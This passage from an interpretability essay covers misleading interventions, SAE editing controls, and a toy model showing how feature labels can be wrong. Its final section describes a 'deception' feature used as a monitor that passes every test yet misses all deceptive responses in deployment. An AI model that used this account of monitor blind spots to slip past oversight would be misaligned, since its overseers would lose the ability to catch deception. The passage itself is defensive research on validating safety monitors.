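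Interventions can mislead too, as Lamsiyah and colleagues explain with a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues. In a simplified version, part of a network's state consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. The second can affect the output but is always 0 in normal operation. The network chooses the verb by some other route. Researchers take a plural sentence, with state (1, 0), and a singular one, with state (0, 0). They copy from the plural sentence to the singular one only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal direction, (1, 1). The singular sentence's state becomes (½, ½). The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, so the diagonal direction seems to represent plurality, even though the network never uses the second number to choose the verb in normal operation.

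The researchers could have found the problem by checking whether states like (½, ½) ever occur naturally. The opposite mistake is also possible when a network has two routes to the same answer, because removing a feature on one route may have no effect even though the network normally uses that feature.

Edits made with an SAE need another control, because replacing an activation vector $h$ with the SAE's reconstruction also removes whatever the SAE failed to capture, and that loss alone may change the model's behaviour. Researchers can avoid this by adding only the intended change, $D(z'-z)$, to $h$, where $D$ holds the feature directions and $z$ and $z'$ are the SAE's codes for $h$ before and after the edit.

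### Testing a concept that nobody can describe

These precautions matter even more for the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues hope to find, since nobody can judge whether a label for one sounds plausible. Pierucci and colleagues propose a procedure but have not yet applied it to a model. Researchers first look for a structure that recurs across prompts and datasets. They then change it and compare the effect with that of equally large changes in random directions, because any large enough change may disrupt a model. The effect can be unfamiliar, as long as researchers can define and measure it consistently. In one example from the paper, the intervention makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words both contain the letter *a*.

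Researchers who search through many structures and many possible effects will find some striking pairings of structure and effect by chance. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want the confirming test to use independent data and a procedure fixed beforehand. The last step is to test whether two of the representations combine, again in contexts not used in the search.

One of their criteria is less convincing. It counts in a candidate's favour if human labels for it are weak or keep changing while the structure itself stays stable. But labels for a meaningless direction would keep changing too, and a description can fail because its writer did a poor job. If failed descriptions counted as evidence, claims about xeno-representations would be as hard to refute as HORSE\*, so the case for a candidate has to rest on the other tests.

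One way to predict the behaviour of a feature that nobody can describe is to learn it from examples, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's moves. We could show someone inputs that activate the feature and inputs that don't, then ask them to sort new inputs without seeing the feature's response. What they have learned serves as C\*, and it is fixed before the test even though nobody has put it into words. A second AI system could take the person's place. If the sorter does no better than chance, or no better than people given the closest human label, the test has found no evidence for a new concept.

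### A test on model B

Model B is small enough to test completely. It represents the red circle as (0, 0), the red square as (0, 1), the blue circle as (1, 1) and the blue square as (1, 0). Suppose researchers have seen the first three codes but not the fourth. They think the first number represents colour and the second represents shape, with 1 for squares. The blue circle is a counterexample, because its second number is also 1.

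The researchers can say that B misclassified the blue circle as a square, or that the second number represents a concept of B's own, which might be $m$ or "anything except a red circle". These proposals all fit the first three objects, but they differ about the fourth, the blue square. If the second number represents shape, with one mistake so far, it should be 1 for the blue square. It should also be 1 if it represents "anything except a red circle", but 0 if it represents $m$. The real value is 0. "Whatever makes the second number 1" fits this result too, but it would have fitted a value of 1 equally well. A defender of shape can still call the blue square another mistake, but then the label is right about only two of the four objects, which is no better than guessing.

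We can also test how the parts combine. Suppose each code is a sum of parts. If the parts are colour and shape, the step from red to blue is the blue circle's code minus the red circle's, which is (1, 1). Adding this to the red square's code gives (1, 2) for the blue square. If the parts are colour and $m$, the step from red to blue is instead (1, 0), because the blue circle and the red square differ only in colour. The red circle and the blue square have the same value of $m$, so adding this step to the red circle's code gives (1, 0) for the blue square. If the parts are shape and $m$, similar reasoning gives (−1, 0). All three accounts fit the other three objects, but they predict different codes for the blue square, and only the prediction from colour and $m$ is correct.

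A probe can read an object's colour from the first number with perfect accuracy. Someone who labelled the number "colour" on that basis would expect flipping it to recolour the object. The table compares this expectation with the result of flipping the number.

| Change | Prediction if the parts are colour and shape | Prediction if the parts are colour and $m$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the first number of the red circle | Blue circle | Blue square | Blue square |
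| Flip the first number of the red square | Blue square | Blue circle | Blue circle |
| Flip the second number of the red circle | Red square | Red square | Red square |
| Flip the second number of the blue circle | Blue square | Blue square | Blue square |

If "colour" is meant to name a part that one can change without changing the shape, the first two rows show that the label is wrong, and no amount of probing would have revealed it. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

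One can still defend the label. The first number is 0 for every red object and 1 for every blue one, and flipping it changes the shape only because the second number, $m$, stays the same. This defence is also a rescue, since it attributes the failure to the second number's label. But it replaces that label with a definite alternative, and the new account correctly predicts the result of every flip, while the old one is right about only half.

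Even a perfect score on four objects is weak evidence, because a wrong account could easily do as well. There are eight possible flips, the four in the table and their reverses. If we assigned the four codes to the objects at random, one assignment in six would predict all eight flips correctly. With eight objects and three-number codes, only one random assignment in 5,040 would predict every flip.

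To test a claim about a model's own concepts, researchers should therefore fix C\* in advance, without referring to the feature's activity on the test cases. They should use C\* to predict how the feature responds to new inputs, what happens when they alter the feature, and how it combines with other features, concentrating on cases where C\* and the human label lead to different predictions. They should then compare the results with a null baseline, such as a random direction, a randomised network or a shuffled description, just as similarity scores need comparing with shuffled data. If the results lead them to change C\*, they should test the new version on new cases.

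The last condition is easy to underestimate. Suppose a researcher has 20 inputs for which C and C\* give opposite predictions, and accepts C\* if it is right about at least 15 of them. Random guesses would pass this test about 2% of the time. But a researcher who tries 100 versions of C\* on the same 20 inputs should expect about two to pass even if none predicts better than chance. Different random seeds also give an SAE different features, so a researcher who can also choose the dictionary has even more chances to find a match.

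Passing these tests doesn't prove that C\* is correct, because another concept might agree with it on every case anyone has tried. But scientific claims in general have this limit, and a critic who proposes another concept can use the same rule to test it.

### A wrong label on a deception monitor

Suppose a company monitors a model using a feature that researchers have labelled "deception", and stops any response that activates it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that safety tests have to start from categories people can specify, such as deception, manipulation and power seeking. A model's behaviour may fit one of these categories even if the internal states that produce it are organised in some other way.

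A square detector that uses Model B's second number is always right about red objects and always wrong about blue ones. The company's monitor could fail in the same way, with the staged lies and honest answers used to check it in place of the red objects, and the situations in which the model is used in place of the blue ones. The monitor would make no mistakes in testing, then miss every deceptive response in use and stop every honest one. Real features are unlikely to reverse so completely, but if one did, the company could not tell from the test results alone.

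The company needs to detect deception in the ordinary sense, so it doesn't help to say that the feature represents a concept of the model's own, DECEPTION\*. That may be true, and it might interest a scientist. Saying that the feature does represent deception and the model sometimes makes mistakes doesn't help the company either, unless someone can say when the mistakes will occur.

Suppressing the feature to make the model more honest would carry a similar risk, because it might also change something else, as flipping B's first number does. If the model could produce the same behaviour in another way, suppression might have no effect on its honesty.

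The company would therefore need to test the monitor on kinds of deception that were not used to find or label the feature. It should also include honest texts that resemble deception, such as fiction about liars, jokes and reports of other people's lies. The tests should check the feature against the human label, because a feature could pass every test as a detector of DECEPTION\* and still be useless as a monitor.
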